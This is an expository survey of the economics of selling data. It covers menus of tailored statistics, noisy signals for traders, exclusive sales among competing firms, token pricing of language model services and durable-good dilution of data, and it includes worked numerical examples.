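When the condition fails, the seller can sometimes earn more than it would by selling a perfect estimate to some buyers and nothing to the rest. Suppose the other customer, besides the supermarket, is a food manufacturer that sells twice as much through shops as through restaurants. It wants to predict 2G + R, which is worth $5 to it. It would value G alone at $4, so it would gain $3 by buying G for $1.

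The company can instead sell the supermarket G − R for $0.50. G − R is also worth only $0.50 to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has no reason to switch and pays $5 for its own forecast. The company collects $5.50 from the two buyers. It would collect $5 if it served only the manufacturer. If it sold G to the supermarket, it would collect only $3 in total, because it would have to cut the manufacturer's price to $2 to keep it from switching.

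For the supermarket, the restaurant figure is noise and halves the product's value. It lowers the value to the manufacturer even more, from $4 to $0.50, because it enters with the wrong sign.

Segura-Rodriguez finds the same pattern in a more general setting. The statistics on the best menu are less correlated than they would be if the seller could observe each buyer's type. In the example, the correlation between the two products falls from 0.89 to 0.32. According to the paper's 2019 version, the distortion harms the buyer who might switch more than it harms the intended buyer. Segura-Rodriguez also finds that every statistic on the best menu contains information about every variable and none contains independent noise.

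Li and colleagues show that a seller never needs to add noise if it has at least as many variables as there are buyer types. It can instead mix in a combination of variables that is unrelated to the other types' targets. The mixture is no better than noise to those types, and the intended buyer is at least as well off. This may explain why few commercial data products contain deliberate noise, though noise has another use when the buyers are rival traders.

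### What tailoring adds to selling raw samples

If Eliaz and Spiegler's seller sold statistics instead of access to raw observations, it could combine the historical and current observations before the user saw them. The table shows the average revenue per user when Li and colleagues' method is applied to the earlier example with one observation from each period and a long-run variance of 2.

| Nowcasters | Access to raw samples | Tailored statistics |
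| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.67 |

At 25%, the seller offers forecasters an index that gives the current observation about half as much weight as the historical one. The best long-run forecast would weight them equally, but the distorted index is still worth 1.28 to forecasters, compared with 1.33 for both observations. Nowcasters want to give the current observation more weight, but they can't once the seller has combined the two. They pay 1.88 for the best nowcast, compared with 1.33 under the single raw-data plan.

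The gain disappears when half the users are nowcasters, because the cheap product then gives no weight to the current observation, making it the same as the history-only plan.

Tailoring earns more than selling raw data when buyers need the same records but combine them differently. Suppose there are two buyers, the wholesaler and an investor who bets on people switching between shops and restaurants. The investor's target is 2G − 2R, worth $8. Any raw sample of the two series is worth four times as much to the investor as to the wholesaler, so the company can earn at most $8 from raw data, by selling only to the investor. If it sells the sum to the wholesaler and the difference to the investor, it earns $10.

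Sometimes the seller gains a lot just by splitting up the dataset. For example, 100 users might each pay $1 for one variable, ten might each pay $10 for a second, and one might pay $100 for a third. If nobody wants more than one variable, the seller can earn $300 by selling them separately, without computing anything, but at most $111 by setting a single price for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues show that with n types of user, the best single product always earns at least 1/n of what the best menu earns, but may earn hardly more than that.

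To tailor statistics, the seller has to know which targets buyers might have, how common each one is and how the variables move together. It also has to know what other data the buyers hold, because if the manufacturer has its own figures for restaurant spending, it can add them to G − R and recover G.

The model lets each buyer choose only one product, but buyers may also be able to combine two. Suppose the supermarket and the wholesaler are joined by an investor whose target is G − 3R, which is worth $10. All three pairs satisfy the condition, so the seller should be able to charge $1, $2 and $10. But the investor could buy G for $1 and G + R for $2, work out R by subtraction and get the full $10 of value for $3. To prevent this, the seller would have to stop customers from buying under two names or sharing what they bought.

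### Computing a menu for a large dataset

The examples have two variables, and the normal distribution keeps the calculations short. For other data, earlier methods require listing every possible state of the world and specifying what each product reveals in each one. This soon becomes impossible as variables are added, since a network of 47 road segments, each either clear or congested, has about 141 trillion possible states.

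*How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally* gives an algorithm that avoids the list. Suppose a traffic company sells information to drivers with different starting points and destinations. After a driver chooses a product, the company does the following:

1. It draws a few dozen traffic situations at random from the distribution of past traffic and adds today's real situation.
2. It computes the most profitable menu as if these were the only situations that could occur, all equally likely.
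3. It sends the driver the message that this menu prescribes for today's situation and charges the matching price.

The company never works out the complete menu. Drivers still have no reason to choose a product meant for another trip, because when they choose, today's traffic is just another random draw to them. The number of draws the company needs depends on the number of driver types, the number of routes and how close it wants to get to the maximum revenue, but not on the number of possible traffic situations. The price varies with the draws, but the company can compute it from a separate set of draws so that it doesn't depend on today's traffic.

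The driver receives a recommended route but no travel times. If two messages would lead a driver to take the same route, the company can merge them without making the product worse for that driver, and other drivers then learn less from the product.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on highway speed measurements taken between March and June 2012 in a part of the Los Angeles County network with 36 junctions and 47 segments. Because they treated the recorded situations as the only possible ones, they could calculate the highest possible revenue. With 40 samples, the algorithm earned about 95% of that maximum, averaged over 50 runs. The drivers were simulated and their preferences were known, so the test shows that a seller can compute a good menu quickly, but not that it could find out what real drivers would pay.

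### Direct and indirect sale

A route recommendation leaves the decision to the driver, but a seller can also act on its information for the customer. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares the two approaches in a financial market. In a direct sale, investors pay to see a version of what the seller knows and trade on it themselves. In an indirect sale, the seller uses its information to build a portfolio and sells investors shares in it.

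A seller who sells information directly to investors can charge them its full value but can't control how they use it. If they all trade heavily, the market price soon reveals much of what they paid for. The seller can limit this by selling the information indirectly, through a fund whose trades it controls. But if the fund can charge only a constant price per share, it can't collect everything its investors gain. Admati and Pfleiderer show that when investors are identical, the better method then depends on how much the market price reveals. If the fund can use more flexible pricing, indirect sale always earns more.

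Bergemann and Bonatti point out that search engines also sell information indirectly. A search engine sells advertising slots next to particular searches instead of selling its predictions of what each user wants, so advertisers reach the right people without learning who they are. In retargeting, the indirect version of a data append, the advertiser supplies a list of its own customers and the publisher uses its data to decide which of them see an advertisement.

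A seller doesn't always gain from controlling how buyers use its information. *Selling Consumer Data for Profit* (2022) models a broker who sells consumer data to a producer without knowing the producer's costs. When the broker sells the data that earns it the most profit, the producer charges each consumer it serves exactly what that consumer is willing to pay. The market outcome would be the same if the broker instead sold access to the consumers or became a retailer itself.

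### Selling answers from a language model

A language model contains much of what its developer learned from training data, and users pay for answers without seeing that data. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, ask how a monopolist should price such a service. Unlike an additional copy of data, each additional answer costs the seller something to compute.

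Users in the model have many tasks and put a different weight w on getting each one right. They can improve an answer with more input tokens (x), the pieces of text in a question and its background material, or with more output tokens (y), the pieces of text that the model generates. They can also pay for fine-tuning tokens (z), which means further training on their own examples and improves the answers to all tasks. In the main version, a task's value is

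w × x^α × y^β × (b + z)^γ

where b is the quality of the model before fine-tuning. The exponents are positive and add up to less than 1, so returns diminish.

A user's type is a whole list of weights, which would normally make the pricing problem intractable. But if the provider sells token allowances that users can divide among their tasks as they like, a single number is enough to describe each user. When α, β and γ are all 1/4, this index is

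θ = √(average of w² over all tasks)

For example, a law firm that puts a weight of 1 on a quarter of the tasks and 0 on the rest has an index of 0.5. A consultancy that puts a weight of 0.5 on every task has the same index. The law firm concentrates its tokens on fewer tasks, but both firms get the same benefit from any allowance and choose the same plan.

The single-crossing property therefore holds, and a provider can sort language model users as easily as a seller can sort coffee drinkers. The provider doesn't have to know what anyone wants to ask, whereas the payments company had to know which forecasts its customers needed.

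In Bergemann and colleagues' worked example, b is 1 and each unit of tokens costs the provider 12.5 cents. Users differ in how much they value a task and in how many tasks they have, and both are uniformly distributed. The table shows what the best menu offers two users, with input, output and fine-tuning tokens added together.

| User's index | Units of tokens | Provider's cost | User pays | Value to user |
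| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.06 | $0.21 | $0.25 |
| 1 | 47 | $5.88 | $6.58 | $8.00 |

The heavy user pays about 14 cents per unit and the lighter user about 42. The provider can get the same result by offering two tariffs. The lighter user pays 8 cents up front and 25 cents per unit, and the heavy user pays 71 cents up front and 12.5 cents per unit, which equals the cost per unit.

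As in the café example, the provider gives the highest type the efficient amount and everyone else less than the efficient amount. The lighter user gets a quarter of the efficient number of tokens. Users with an index below one third, who make up 56% of the total, get nothing, although each would be worth serving a little. Only 11% of users fine-tune the model, when 25% would be efficient.

In this example, a provider that could also control which tasks its tokens are used for could sell plans for particular uses and would earn an eighth more profit. Suppose translators care only about translation, programmers care only about code, and programmers would pay more. The provider could sell each group a plan that works only for its own task and charge each group the full value of its plan. If tokens were unrestricted, programmers would buy the translators' cheaper plan. With two types of user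 and exponents of 1/4, the condition for taking the whole surplus is the same inequality as for statistics, with task weights in place of targets.

Later slides by Bergemann and colleagues show that control over tasks is worthless if a user's index doesn't indicate which tasks the user cares about most. Simple token allowances are then the best possible menu. The revised paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, describes these allowances as committed-spend contracts, in which the user pays for a budget and spends it on tokens priced at cost. The lighter user in the example would pay 21 cents for a budget that buys 6 cents' worth of tokens.

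Many consumer plans look like this. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin gives the example of Anthropic's subscriptions, which ran from $20 to $200 a month and differed in how much computing the customer could use. According to *The State of AI*, GitHub announced that its coding assistant Copilot would switch to token-based credits in June 2026.

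Developers who build on these models usually pay a constant price per token with no subscription fee. In the theory, a provider would charge this way if it wanted to maximize the total value created, and Smolin takes it as a sign that providers care more about growth than about current profit. Competition could have the same effect, since it also pushes prices towards cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that the cost and quality of an answer both depend on the task, and a fixed price per token reflects neither. The paper proposes a platform where providers compete to do each task at a guaranteed level of quality.

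Free or cheap open models limit what a provider can charge. In the slides' model of a leading provider and open competitors who sell at cost, users with a low index choose the open models. Users with a high index buy as much from the leader as they would from a monopolist. Users in between might buy a small plan from the leader and top it up with open models, so the leader sells them just enough tokens that they have no reason to top up. Smolin expects the leader to cut its prices for these users in particular.

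### When answers earn more than a data licence

Selling predictions lets a data owner charge according to use. Suppose a weather company has two customers, an insurer that makes 1,000 decisions a year and another that makes 100. A forecast is worth $1 per decision to both. If the company licenses its archive and the insurers make their own forecasts, it can charge $100 and earn $200 from both, or charge $1,000 and earn $1,000 from the larger insurer alone. As with the two supermarkets, offering a degraded version wouldn't help. If the company sells forecasts at $1 each, it earns $1,100 less the cost of producing them. Selling forecasts is therefore more profitable than licensing the archive as long as each forecast costs less than about 9 cents to produce.

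Answers also make it easier for customers to judge quality before spending much. Bergemann and Bonatti note that advertisers who pay only when a consumer responds can measure over time how good the underlying data is. But buyers of a single index have to trust the seller's weights, whereas they could check raw records against other sources.

A licence is the better choice when the buyer can do something with the data that the seller can't. Li and colleagues say their theory applies to training machine learning models. The buyer's "action" is then its choice of model, so the tailored product would be a finished model and the buyer would never see the data. A hospital group could sell a diagnostic model this way if its own records were enough to train it. A newspaper can't do the same for a developer of a general language model, because the best model also depends on all the other text the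 developer has, so one of them would need the other's data to train it.

The newspaper may also sell answers from its archive to its own readers. If a licence lets the developer's model answer the same questions, the newspaper will lose some of those sales, and the fee has to cover the lost profit.

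## What changes when the buyers compete with one another?

A supermarket that buys a demand forecast cares whether the supermarket across the street buys it too, but has no reason to care whether a warehouse company does. When customers are rivals, each sale changes what the data is worth to the others. A data seller may then earn more by turning some customers away or lowering the quality of its data, even if it knows exactly what every customer wants and would pay.

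### Selling noise to traders

*A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) studies this problem in a financial market. When informed traders act on what they know, people who haven't paid for the information can infer part of it from the share price. They can infer more when the information is more accurate or when the seller spreads it more widely. The seller can earn more by adding a different random error to the information each customer receives.

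Suppose traders initially know a share's value with precision 1, and unrelated buying and selling with variance 1 partly hides what informed traders do. The seller knows the value exactly and gives each of many traders a signal with precision s and an independent error. Traders with better signals trade more heavily, so the price reveals the value with precision s². Everyone can see the price, so buying a signal raises a trader's precision from 1 + s² to 1 + s² + s. For traders with a standard form of risk aversion and a risk tolerance of $1, the signal is worth

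value per trader = ½ ln(1 + s/(1 + s²))

| Precision of each signal | Precision of the price | Value per trader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | $0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | $0.20 |
| 4 | 16 | $0.11 |
| 20 | 400 | $0.02 |

The seller earns the most at s = 1, where traders learn exactly as much from the price as they knew at the start. If the seller gave everyone the exact value, the price would reveal it and nobody would pay for the data. The errors also have to differ from trader to trader, because if all traders got the same inexact signal, the price would largely reveal that signal and the seller could earn at most $0.14 per trader.

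In this example, no single trader is large enough to move the price. García and Sangiorgi (2011), in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, consider traders who know that their own orders move the price. They find that the seller should either sell very imprecise information to as many traders as possible, as a newsletter does, or sell the most precise information it can to a small number. Selling to many traders earns more when the benefit of spreading risk among them outweighs the harm from their competition.

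Restricting financial data can also hurt people who never trade on it. *Differential Access to Price Information in Financial Markets* (Easley, O'Hara and Yang, 2016) finds that when exchanges sell price data, rather than every trader seeing it, companies' cost of capital rises, prices become more volatile and traders have less incentive to research what companies are worth.

### When an exclusive sale earns more

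Two firms sell the same product and decide at the same time how much to produce. The price in dollars is θ − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs and θ is the strength of demand. θ is equally likely to be 18 or 30, and production costs nothing. A data seller knows the value of θ.

Without data, each firm produces 8 units and earns $64 on average. If only the first firm has the data, it produces 5 units when demand is weak and 11 when it is strong, and earns $73 on average. The second firm still produces 8 and earns $64. If both have the data, each produces 6 units when demand is weak and 10 when it is strong, and earns $68. The table shows average profits before the firms pay for data, and consumers' surplus, which is the most consumers would have paid minus what they did pay.

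| Who has the data | First firm | Second firm | Most the seller can charge in total | Consumers' surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $64 | $64 | – | $128 |
| First firm only | $73 | $64 | $9 | $132.50 |
| Both | $68 | $68 | $8 | $136 |

The data is a strategic substitute here, worth $9 to a firm that has it alone but only $4 to each firm if both have it, so the seller earns more from an exclusive sale. When demand is strong, a sole buyer can produce 3 extra units knowing that its rival won't expand. If the rival expands too, the product's price falls and each firm adds only 2 units.

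The exclusive sale earns the seller $1 more than a sale to both firms but leaves consumers $3.50 worse off. Each firm ends up with $64 either way. The exclusive buyer also has to trust the seller, which could collect $9 from one firm and then still get $4 from the other.

Adding noise to the data wouldn't help the seller in this example. If each firm received θ plus an independent error with the same variance as θ, it would pay only $2.88, and the seller would collect $5.76 in total.

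Now suppose the firms sell different brands and compete by setting prices. Each firm's sales equal θ minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Without data, both firms charge $8 and earn $128. A firm that has the data alone earns $132.50, and if both have it, they earn $136 each. An informed firm raises its price when demand is strong, and can raise it further if its rival does the same. The data is now worth $4.50 to a sole buyer and $8 to each of two buyers, so the seller earns $16 by selling to both, provided each firm expects the other to buy.

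### Price and quantity competition in larger markets

*Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) extends this comparison to a market with many firms. Each firm already has its own estimate of demand, and the firms' errors are independent. The seller has another estimate, which it can sell to all or some of the firms, with or without added noise.

A single number, β, describes how the firms compete. It is how much a firm changes its action when it expects the average action of all firms to be one unit higher. β is positive when firms set prices, because a firm raises its price if it expects others to raise theirs, and negative when they choose quantities, because a firm cuts output if it expects others to produce more. The more similar the products are, the further β is from zero.

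Under price competition, the seller gives everyone its best data. Under quantity competition, it does so only if competition is mild enough. Let R be the precision of the seller's data divided by the precision of a firm's own estimate. The seller holds nothing back if

β ≥ −(1 + R)

Below this threshold, the seller restricts its data because firms that rely on the same data make the same mistakes. If the data overstates demand, they all produce too much and the price falls. But errors in the firms' own estimates largely cancel out across the market. The seller is more willing to serve every firm when its data is much better than the firms' own, since the shared error is then small.

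Suppose each firm's own estimate has precision 1 and the seller's has precision 2, so the threshold is −3. The seller can restrict its data in two ways, and it earns the same amount either way.

| β | Share of firms served, at full quality | Precision offered, if it serves everyone | Gain over selling full quality to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 100% | 2.00 | 0% |
| −5 | 60% | 0.67 | 7% |
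| −10 | 30% | 0.25 | 41% |
| −20 | 15% | 0.11 | 120% |

The two ways are equivalent because both limit the market's overall reliance on the seller's data to the same level. A firm that buys data of precision s gets a share s/(1 + s) of its total precision from the seller. The seller's profit is highest when this share, averaged over all firms, equals R/|β|, which is 0.4 when β is −5. Full-quality data gives a share of two thirds, so selling it to 60% of firms produces an average of 0.4. Selling data of precision 0.67 to every firm produces the same average, because each firm then has a share of 0.4.

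The seller could also sell full-quality data to 30% of firms and data of precision 0.4 to the rest. Firms would then pay different prices for premium and basic versions of the same data, even though they have no hidden differences for the seller to sort them by. Offering both versions earns the seller nothing extra, so this explains why different versions might exist better than why a seller would bother to make them.

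Even with the best policy, the seller earns less when competition among buyers is strong. At β = −5, it earns 15% of what it would earn from firms that didn't affect one another. It loses more if firms can see what their rivals do and infer what those rivals know. In Bimpikis and colleagues' simulations, strong leakage of this kind reduces the seller's profit under price competition by up to 95%. At β = −2, the leakage leads the seller to offer data at 8% of the maximum precision instead of at full precision.

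If the firms' production costs differ, the seller offers the low-cost firms more accurate data at a higher price. When the cost gap is large enough, the seller sells only to the low-cost firms, which adds to the advantage they already had.

Under the formula in *Information Sale and Competition*, the seller never restricts sales when there are only two or three firms. The exclusive sale in the two-firm example is profitable because those firms know only the average level of demand. Firms with good estimates of their own would depend less on shared knowledge, and the seller could earn more by selling to both.

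### Imprecise data for firms that take the price as given

A seller may also offer poor data to firms that are each too small to affect the price. *Selling information to competitive firms* (Kastl, Pagnozzi and Piccolo, 2018) models such firms, whose owners buy information about their own managers. Suppose each firm can produce one unit, at a cost of $1 in half the firms and $5 in the rest. Only the manager knows the cost, so a low-cost manager can ask for $5 and keep the extra $4. The product sells for $7 if every firm produces, and the price rises steadily as high-cost firms stop producing, reaching $11 when all of them have stopped.

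At a price of $7, an owner without data could pay the manager $5 and earn $2 for certain. Offering $1 is better because, although half of all managers then refuse to produce, the owner earns $6 from each of the others, for an average of $3. An audit that always revealed the true cost would raise the average to $4, so owners would pay up to $1 for it.

Now suppose the audit identifies only three quarters of high-cost managers and reports the rest as low-cost. The owners of firms with misreported managers offer $1, and those firms produce nothing. Output falls by an eighth and the price rises to $8. An owner without data earns $3.50, and one with the imperfect audit earns $4.63. The imperfect audit is therefore worth about $1.13, more than the perfect one.

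Every owner pays more for this audit but still keeps $3.50 instead of $3. Consumers lose, because they pay $1 more and get fewer units. Better information helps each firm produce, which Kastl and colleagues call the incentive effect, but the extra output lowers what all firms earn, which they call the price effect.

The price effect is stronger when consumers respond little to price and when high costs are common. If idling all the high-cost firms in the example would raise the price only to $8, the seller would offer the perfect audit. Requiring accurate audits wouldn't solve the original problem, because the seller could earn the same amount by selling a perfect audit to three quarters of owners.

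Strong competition between information sellers leads them to offer full accuracy to everyone. Joint purchasing by the firms makes the outcome worse. If all owners bought a single audit together, they would choose one that recognised only a quarter of high-cost managers, and the market price would rise to $10. This happens because the group considers how the audit affects the market price, which an owner buying alone ignores.

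### Charging for what a rival won't learn

So far, the worst that could happen to a firm that refused to buy was that it stayed uninformed in a market where others had the data. A seller can make refusing worse by threatening to inform the firm's rivals. In *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2023) study how much such a threat is worth. In their main example, a platform knows which of two products a shopper wants, and two merchants each choose one product to offer. A merchant with profitability v gains v if it offers the right product and loses αv if its rival does.

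Suppose v is $10 for both merchants and each product is equally likely to be the right one. A merchant that refuses the platform's offer has to guess, while the platform tells the other merchant which product is right. The refusing merchant gets $10 × (½ − α) on average. The platform can charge each merchant the difference between this amount and what the merchant gets by accepting.

| What the platform does if both accept | Platform's revenue, α = 0.5 | Platform's revenue, α = 1.5 |
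| --- | --- | --- |
| Informs both merchants | $10 | $10 |
| Informs one merchant | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| Informs neither merchant | $5 | $15 |

When α is 0.5, the platform earns the most by informing both merchants. When α is 1.5, a merchant loses more from its rival's success than it gains from its own. Each merchant then pays $7.50 to keep its rival uninformed, and the platform collects $15 without giving anyone data. This works only if merchants believe that the platform would inform their rivals if they refused to pay.

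When merchants' profitability is hidden, the platform has to use a menu that also screens them. Suppose each merchant's profitability is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. The most profitable mechanism recommends the right product to a merchant in either of two cases:

- Its rival's profitability is below $5.
- Its own profitability exceeds $5 by at least α times as much as its rival's does.

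Otherwise, the platform recommends the wrong product. With α = 0.5, merchants at $9 and $8 both get the right advice, but at $9 and $6, only the $9 merchant does. A merchant at $3 gets the right advice exactly when its rival is below $5, which is half the time and no better than guessing. The merchant can't tell when the advice is wrong, so it has no reason to do the opposite of what the platform recommends.

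The platform can favour one merchant only so far, because if its advice to the weaker merchant were wrong more than half the time, that merchant would do the opposite. A seller of machinery doesn't face this limit, since a customer who is refused a machine can't get one by reversing the seller's advice. Bonatti and colleagues find that the limit matters more as competition becomes more intense, which leaves the monopolist less room to distort who gets information.

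### Why merchants buy data that lowers their revenue

Liu, Lu and Wang (2026), in *The Source of Data Value*, apply the same reasoning to a marketplace that takes a commission on sales and also sells merchants data for personalised pricing. They divide the value of the data into two parts. The sales-revenue effect, G, is the change in a merchant's revenue when both merchants use the data instead of neither. The competition-threat effect, T, is the revenue a merchant loses if it refuses and its rival gets the data alone. If the commission rate is γ, then

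fee per merchant = (1 − γ)(G + T)

platform's gain from two merchants = 2G + 2(1 − γ)T

For example, two merchants each have revenue of $4 million without data. If both use the data to personalise prices, they compete for each shopper separately, and each merchant's revenue falls to $2 million. If only one uses the data, its revenue is $4.5 million and the other's is $1 million. G is therefore −$2 million and T is $3 million. The revenue proportions come from the standard model of two shops at opposite ends of a street, with shoppers spread evenly between them.

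With a 15% commission, the platform can charge each merchant $850,000. It collects $1.7 million in fees and loses $600,000 in commissions, for a gain of $1.1 million. Each merchant's profit drops from $3.4 million to $850,000. Shoppers together pay $4 million less, so they gain unless the privacy they lose is worth more to them than that. A platform with a commission above one third wouldn't offer the data, because it would lose more in commissions than it gained in fees.

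Both merchants buy the data service here even though it halves their revenue, so strong demand for such a service is poor evidence that it improves sales.

The threat disappears if shoppers can refuse to share their data and still buy. If only one merchant has the service, that merchant would use a shopper's data to charge as much as the uninformed rival's price allows, so the shopper gains nothing by sharing. If all shoppers mind sharing data at least a little, none of them share it, and a merchant that refuses the service still makes its $4 million. The platform can then charge only for additional revenue, and it offers the service only if the data doesn't reduce merchants' sales.

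That protects the merchants but not always the shoppers. In a market where everyone already buys, the additional revenue may come from charging more to shoppers who stay anonymous. Liu and colleagues find that capping those prices at what they would be without data would prevent this.

### Selling to one's own competitor

The data seller may also compete with the buyers. A marketplace with its own retail business competes with the merchants who might buy its demand data, and a newspaper competes with an AI service that answers questions from its archive. Falconer and colleagues add this competition to the problem of the firm deciding whether to launch a product. In their model, the seller loses τ dollars in its own business for each dollar the data adds to the buyer's expected payoff.

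If τ is 1 or more, the seller can't gain by selling, because no buyer pays more than the data is worth to it. If τ is below 1, a sale can still be profitable, but the seller has less to gain from buyers with a low willingness to pay.

Without this rivalry, the seller stops serving confident firms when more than half of its potential customers are uncertain. If τ is 0.5, selling to a confident firm for $2 costs the seller $1 in lost business, so it stops serving confident firms when more than a third of its potential customers are uncertain.

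When buyers compete, the seller offers sceptical firms the same cheap report, which detects half of the strong cases, but uses it more often. The seller switches to this report from selling full information to everyone when uncertain firms make up more than a fifth of the market, compared with a third when buyers don't compete.

If every belief about demand is equally common, the seller offers full information at a single price of 5/(2 − τ) dollars. As τ rises from 0 to 0.5, the price increases from $2.50 to $3.33 and the share of firms that buy falls from a half to a third. Falconer and colleagues show that stronger rivalry never raises the average accuracy of buyers' decisions, whatever the mix of beliefs. But it can simplify the menu, because for any smooth spread of beliefs with no gaps, the seller does best with a single price for full information once τ is close enough to 1.

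### Rivalry for workers and machines

Firms in unrelated industries can still compete for the same workers and capital. Carl-Christian Groh's *Data and Inequality* shows that this competition alone makes data worth less to each firm as more firms have it. Firms in the model rent capital first and hire workers later, once they know how profitable they will be. A firm with data knows this from the start, so it can also choose how much capital to rent based on its profitability.

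The seller's policy depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. Below 1, the two are complements, like trucks and drivers. Above 1, they are substitutes. It also depends on θ, now the percentage by which a firm's revenue rises when it uses 1% more of both. A monopolist sells to every firm when

1 ≤ σ ≤ 1/(1 − θ)

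If θ is 0.8, this range runs from 1 to 5. The monopolist leaves some firms without data if σ is far enough below 1 or far enough above 1/(1 − θ).

An extreme case shows why. Suppose each machine needs exactly one worker, and the economy has one machine and one worker per firm on average. Half of all firms will turn out to have no demand. A firm with demand earns $200 times the square root of the number of machines it runs. If every firm has data, only those with demand rent machines, and every worker has a job. If workers and machine owners then earn the same amount, each gets about $35.

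If a few firms lack data, half of them rent machines they can't use. This leaves some workers without a machine, and competition for jobs pushes the wage towards zero. The rent on a machine doubles to about $71. The higher rent hurts firms without data most, because they pay rent even when they have no demand, but pay wages only when they have some.

| | Every firm has data | A few firms lack data |
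| --- | --- | --- |
| Wage | $35 | close to $0 |
| Rent per machine | $35 | $71 |
| Profit with data, before paying for it | $71 | $71 |
| Profit without data | $47 | $35 |
| Most a firm would pay for data | $24 | $35 |

The monopolist can charge 50% more by refusing to sell to a few firms. Total output hardly changes, but workers lose nearly all their income to the owners of machines. Wages wouldn't collapse like this in practice, because firms can usually adjust the number of workers per machine to some extent.

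When capital and labor are close substitutes, the effect is reversed. Firms without data respond to strong demand by hiring more workers, while informed firms rely more on capital. Restricting data then keeps wages high, which hurts uninformed firms most and again raises what a firm would pay for data. The next table compares a monopolist with competing data sellers, who would drive the price of data to zero.

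| Capital and labor | Monopolist's policy | Workers | Capital owners | Firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong complements | Restricts access | Lose | Gain | Lose |
| σ between 1 and 1/(1 − θ) | Sells to all | No change | No change | Lose |
| Strong substitutes | Restricts access | Gain | Lose | Lose |

Firms lose in every row because they pay for data that competition would have made free. When the monopolist restricts access, firms with and without data also keep less than they would if the monopolist sold to everyone.

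*Data and Inequality* cites strong evidence that capital and labor are complements in practice (σ < 1), which suggests that a data monopoly could lower wages. But the theorem proves only that the monopolist restricts access when σ is low enough, and it gives no threshold. It doesn't determine what the monopolist does when σ is just below 1, so evidence of complementarity alone doesn't establish that workers lose.

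## Can a seller keep its monopoly power after the first copies are sold?

The firm that bought exclusive demand data for $9 had to trust the seller not to sell the same data to its rival a week later. The economist Ronald Coase described a related problem for durable goods in 1972. A monopolist that sells refrigerators at a high price will later want to cut the price to sell to households that haven't bought one. Households expect the cut and wait for it. *The effect of a finite time horizon in the durable good monopoly* (2014) recounts Coase's conclusion that a monopolist can't charge more than a competitive seller would if it can change its price often enough. The first proof, from 1986, assumed an endless future and buyers who are each too small to affect the outcome.

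Liu, Ma and Veldkamp apply this argument to data in *Data Sales and Data Dilution*. Unlike a refrigerator, a copy of the data also becomes less valuable to its buyer each time a rival buys one.

### If the seller could promise to stop

Suppose 200 firms could use a dataset. Each year, every firm competes against one other firm drawn at random. The data lowers a firm's production costs, which earns it $100 that year if its rival lacks the data. If the rival has the data too, the two firms compete the gain away and neither earns anything from it. When a share s of firms has the data, a copy is therefore worth

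yearly value of a copy = 100 × (1 − s)

With 100 copies in use, each is worth $50 a year, for a total of $5,000. With 50 or 150 copies, the total is only $3,750, so the seller would like to sell exactly 100.

Suppose buyers and the seller both have a discount factor of 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to them now. A permanent copy that provides $50 of value a year is then worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = $500. A seller that could promise never to sell more than 100 copies would sell them all at once and collect $50,000.

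### If it can't

Once the seller has that money, it will want to break its promise. A 101st firm would pay about $495 for a copy. That sale would cost the first 100 buyers about $5 each, or $500 in total, but the seller would bear none of that loss.

A contract that limits how many copies the seller can sell is hard to enforce. Liu and colleagues point out that the seller could rename the dataset, combine its variables differently or add a little noise, and buyers would struggle to prove that the new product was the old one. Each buyer might also wait for another to pay for the lawsuit. A ban on resale by buyers is easier to enforce because the single seller has a strong reason to sue. Liu and colleagues assume in their model that such bans work.

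Without a believable promise, the seller sells more copies every year. Each year, it weighs the price of one more copy against two losses. The extra copy lowers the price of the others it sells that year, and it uses up a customer who would have paid next year's price. Prices are proportional to the share of firms still without the data. If a fraction δ of that share remains after each year's sales, the gain and the losses balance when

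δ = (1 − δ) + γδ²

where γ is the seller's discount factor. The solution is

δ = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ

A buyer knows that the value of its copy will shrink by the factor δ each year. If u is the share of firms without the data after this year's sales and β is the buyers' discount factor, the buyer will pay

price of a permanent copy = 100u/(1 − βδ)

With both discount factors at 0.9, δ is 0.76, so the seller reaches 24% of the remaining firms each year.

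| Year | Copies sold that year | Firms with the data | Price of a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 48 | $240 |
| 2 | 37 | 85 | $183 |
| 3 | 28 | 112 | $139 |
| 5 | 16 | 149 | $80 |
| 10 | 4 | 187 | $20 |

Even the first buyers pay less than half of the $500 they would pay under commitment, although fewer firms have the data at that point. In today's money, the seller earns $24,025 in all. When both sides have the same discount factor β, the formulas give

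share of commitment revenue = 2√(1 − β)/(1 + √(1 − β))

For data of a given quality, this calculation gives the seller about 48% of commitment revenue at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 18% at 0.99. Patient buyers pay less, relative to what the data could be worth, because they care more about the later years, when most rivals will have it. The discount factor also depends on how often the seller can make new offers. A factor of 0.9 per year is the same as 0.99 per five weeks, so a seller that can make new offers every five weeks instead of once a year loses most of its remaining monopoly power.

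Unlike Coase's households, these buyers gain nothing by waiting. The seller always charges them the full value of a copy, and that value falls only because more of their rivals have one.

### How subscriptions restore the power

Under a subscription, a firm pays each year for that year's use and loses the benefit if it stops paying. Suppose the seller has 100 subscribers paying $50 a year and adds ten more. The data is now worth $45 a year to each of the 110 subscribers, so annual revenue falls from $5,000 to $4,950. The seller bears this loss itself, so it has no reason to expand. Apart from the cost of setting up the service, it earns as much each year as if it had promised to limit the number of subscribers.

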